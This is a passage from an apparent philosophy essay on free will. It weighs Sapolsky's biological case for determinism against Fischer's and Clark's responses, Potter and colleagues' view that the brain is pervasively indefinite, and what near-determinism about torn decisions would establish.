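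A third possibility is that the choices were completely determined but the scanner was too crude to show it. *Stochasticity Versus Determinacy in Neurobiology* (2021) doubts that such recordings can establish whether people have free will, and denies that randomness in neurons could prove that they do.

Balaguer's general answer to psychological experiments is that they show unconscious influences on only some decisions. In one experiment, magnetic stimulation of one side of the brain affected whether people raised a left or a right finger. He compares this with a weighted coin, which does not show that the tosses of a fair coin are determined. Influences on some decisions therefore don't establish that all decisions are influenced, but as psychologists find influences on more kinds of decision, it becomes less likely that any are free of them.

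### Sapolsky's argument from biology

Robert Sapolsky's *Determined* (2023) traces the causes of human behavior further and further back to argue that it is determined. Clark's sympathetic review, *What's Wrong With Determinism?*, explains that Sapolsky begins with a person's intention and the state of the brain at that moment, then works back through everything that produced them. These causes include the morning's hormone levels, past trauma, the parents' income, conditions in the womb, genes, and whether one's ancestors were farmers or herders. Nobody chose any of these. Sapolsky challenges believers in free will to find a neuron whose behavior is independent of its whole biological past.

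In a review of *Determined*, Fischer objects that Sapolsky overlooks the difference between causation and *deterministic* causation. A neuron's behavior could depend on its whole biological past without that past making the behavior inevitable. Someone who believes in probabilistic causes can therefore accept every cause Sapolsky lists and still deny that behavior is determined.

This objection applies regardless of the number of causes. A driver's age, tiredness and speed, the state of the tires and the ice on the road may all contribute to a crash. Together they might raise its probability from one in a million to one in ten, and other causes might raise it further. But a list of causes, however long, does not show that the probability was 1. A survey of biology has the same weakness as Galton's notebook, because no two people ever have exactly the same brain and past.

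Sapolsky's best-known example is a university graduation at which a man is collecting garbage. Sapolsky says that if this man and one of the graduates could exchange their whole pasts, including their genes, their time in the womb and their childhoods, they would also exchange places, and that this is what he means by determinism. Fischer answers that the example illustrates determinism but is not evidence for it. If the laws are probabilistic, the exchange might only make it very likely that the garbage collector would graduate. That would still show how much both people owe to luck, but not that either life was inevitable.

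Fischer thinks science has not settled whether Sapolsky's kind of determinism is true, and notes that some neuroscientists, including Kevin Mitchell, reject it. He mentions people who achieve extraordinary things after a very bad start in life, but admits that they do not refute Sapolsky, who could always point to other causes. Sapolsky's claim is hard to test when nobody can list all the causes in advance.

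He also complains that Sapolsky does not argue against compatibilism. Sapolsky assumes from the outset that free will requires indeterminism, so he thinks evidence that the brain is deterministic settles the matter. A compatibilist could accept all the evidence and still ask whether the graduate and the garbage collector respond to reasons.

Sapolsky replies that people once blamed those with epilepsy or schizophrenia for their behavior and stopped when they understood the causes. He expects that understanding the causes of all behavior would end blame. Fischer calls this a hasty generalization. The causes of a seizure bypass a person's ability to deliberate, whereas the causes of an ordinary decision often work through it.

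Clark, who agrees with Sapolsky about much of this, allows that there may be indeterminism in nature but recommends determinism as a useful perspective that makes people more compassionate and effective. Knowing the causes of crime can help us reduce it, but it would help just as much if those causes were probabilistic. A program that halves the chance that a teenager will join a gang is worth having even if nothing determines what a particular teenager will do.

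### Is the uncertainty everywhere?

Potter and colleagues think that both near-determinists and many libertarians start from the wrong picture, which they call "determinism-plus-randomness". In this picture, the brain runs deterministically except when a random event interrupts it. Some libertarians argue that the interruption must come early, while a person is thinking of reasons, and others that it must come at the moment of decision. Potter and colleagues count these libertarian views as another form of near-determinism, because they treat deterministic behavior as normal.

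Mitchell holds that everything is slightly indefinite all the time, and their alternative, "pervasive indefiniteness", applies this view to the brain. A large molecule in a cell collides with other molecules about 100 trillion times a second, and they think each collision involves some real uncertainty. They also see the brain as a chaotic system, similar in some ways to a turbulent fluid, so these small uncertainties can grow. The brain would therefore not need a special mechanism, like a Geiger counter, to amplify a single event.

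They cite a 2024 study of turbulence by Bandak and colleagues in which the random motion of molecules affected even the largest movements of a fluid within a short time. If brains behave similarly, Pereboom's averaging would fail for at least some brain activity. But this depends on how quickly the uncertainty grows. By their own account, it may take hundreds of millions of years to noticeably affect the orbits of the planets. To affect a decision, it would have to grow enough in a few seconds or less, inside an organ that often suppresses the effects of small disturbances.

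Their case also requires the uncertainty to be real and not just a gap in our knowledge. They cite Bell's theorem against hidden variables, but Bohm's hidden-variable theory is consistent with the theorem. If Bohm's theory is true, a brain could be both turbulent and deterministic.

If Potter and colleagues are right about the physics, there are always many things a person could do next, so no one needs to explain how freedom could exist in a deterministic brain. The difficult question is where control comes from. To do what it wants, an animal has to prevent nearly all of the countless other things that are physically possible. A woman reaching for a cup, for example, has to keep her hand from going in thousands of other directions.

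They answer that the organization of a living thing limits what its parts do. The laws governing the parts leave some possibilities open, and the organization of the whole system can help settle which one happens. An animal can therefore direct its behavior without controlling every molecule. They describe this as a kind of libertarianism and leave the details to a companion paper.

Asking where control comes from is useful because indeterminism alone does not give anyone control. But a system's organization can also produce control without indeterminism. Potter and colleagues quote Daniel Dennett's example of a robot explorer designed to resist small random disturbances so that it behaves deterministically. It could still steer around rocks and avoid cliffs. A compatibilist can therefore also ask where control comes from, and much of the same biology would help answer the question.

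Using this account to defend libertarian free will also creates a tension. The better an organism prevents unwanted possibilities, the more reliably its reasons settle what it does, and the closer its decisions come to being virtually determined. This doesn't threaten libertarian free will when a person clearly prefers one option. But when she is torn, her reasons leave at least two options open, and Potter and colleagues, like Balaguer and Kane, have to explain how she controls which one she takes.

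### What near-determinism would establish

If near-determinism about torn decisions is true, nobody has the freedom that Balaguer describes. An incompatibilist who believes free will requires a real chance of choosing otherwise could conclude that we lack free will, but she would also have to argue that a one-in-a-million chance is not enough. She could not rely on the consequence argument as it stands, because it assumes that the past and the laws of nature *entail* what people do. Compatibilists would have little to worry about, since they usually count a decision as free if the person's own reasons make it almost certain.

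Even if each decision were nearly determined, a whole life would not be nearly inevitable. Suppose that every time a woman makes a decision, she has a 99.9 percent chance of choosing one particular option. The probability that she chooses the likelier option in all of 10,000 decisions is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. She will almost certainly choose an unlikely option at least once, and that choice may change which decisions she faces later.

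Random events outside the brain could also alter a life. Potter and colleagues note that cosmic rays can damage DNA and cause cancer. If a ray strikes at random and a man gives up his job because of the resulting cancer, his decision may have been almost certain once he was ill, but nothing before his birth made it so. This would be true even if neural events were strictly determined, because random events outside the brain could still affect it.

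Near-determinism could be true even if determinism is false. Evidence for it would have to show that random variation in neurons cancels out before affecting a decision, or that hidden biases make one option overwhelmingly likely even when people feel torn. The failure to explain libertarian free will is not evidence of either.
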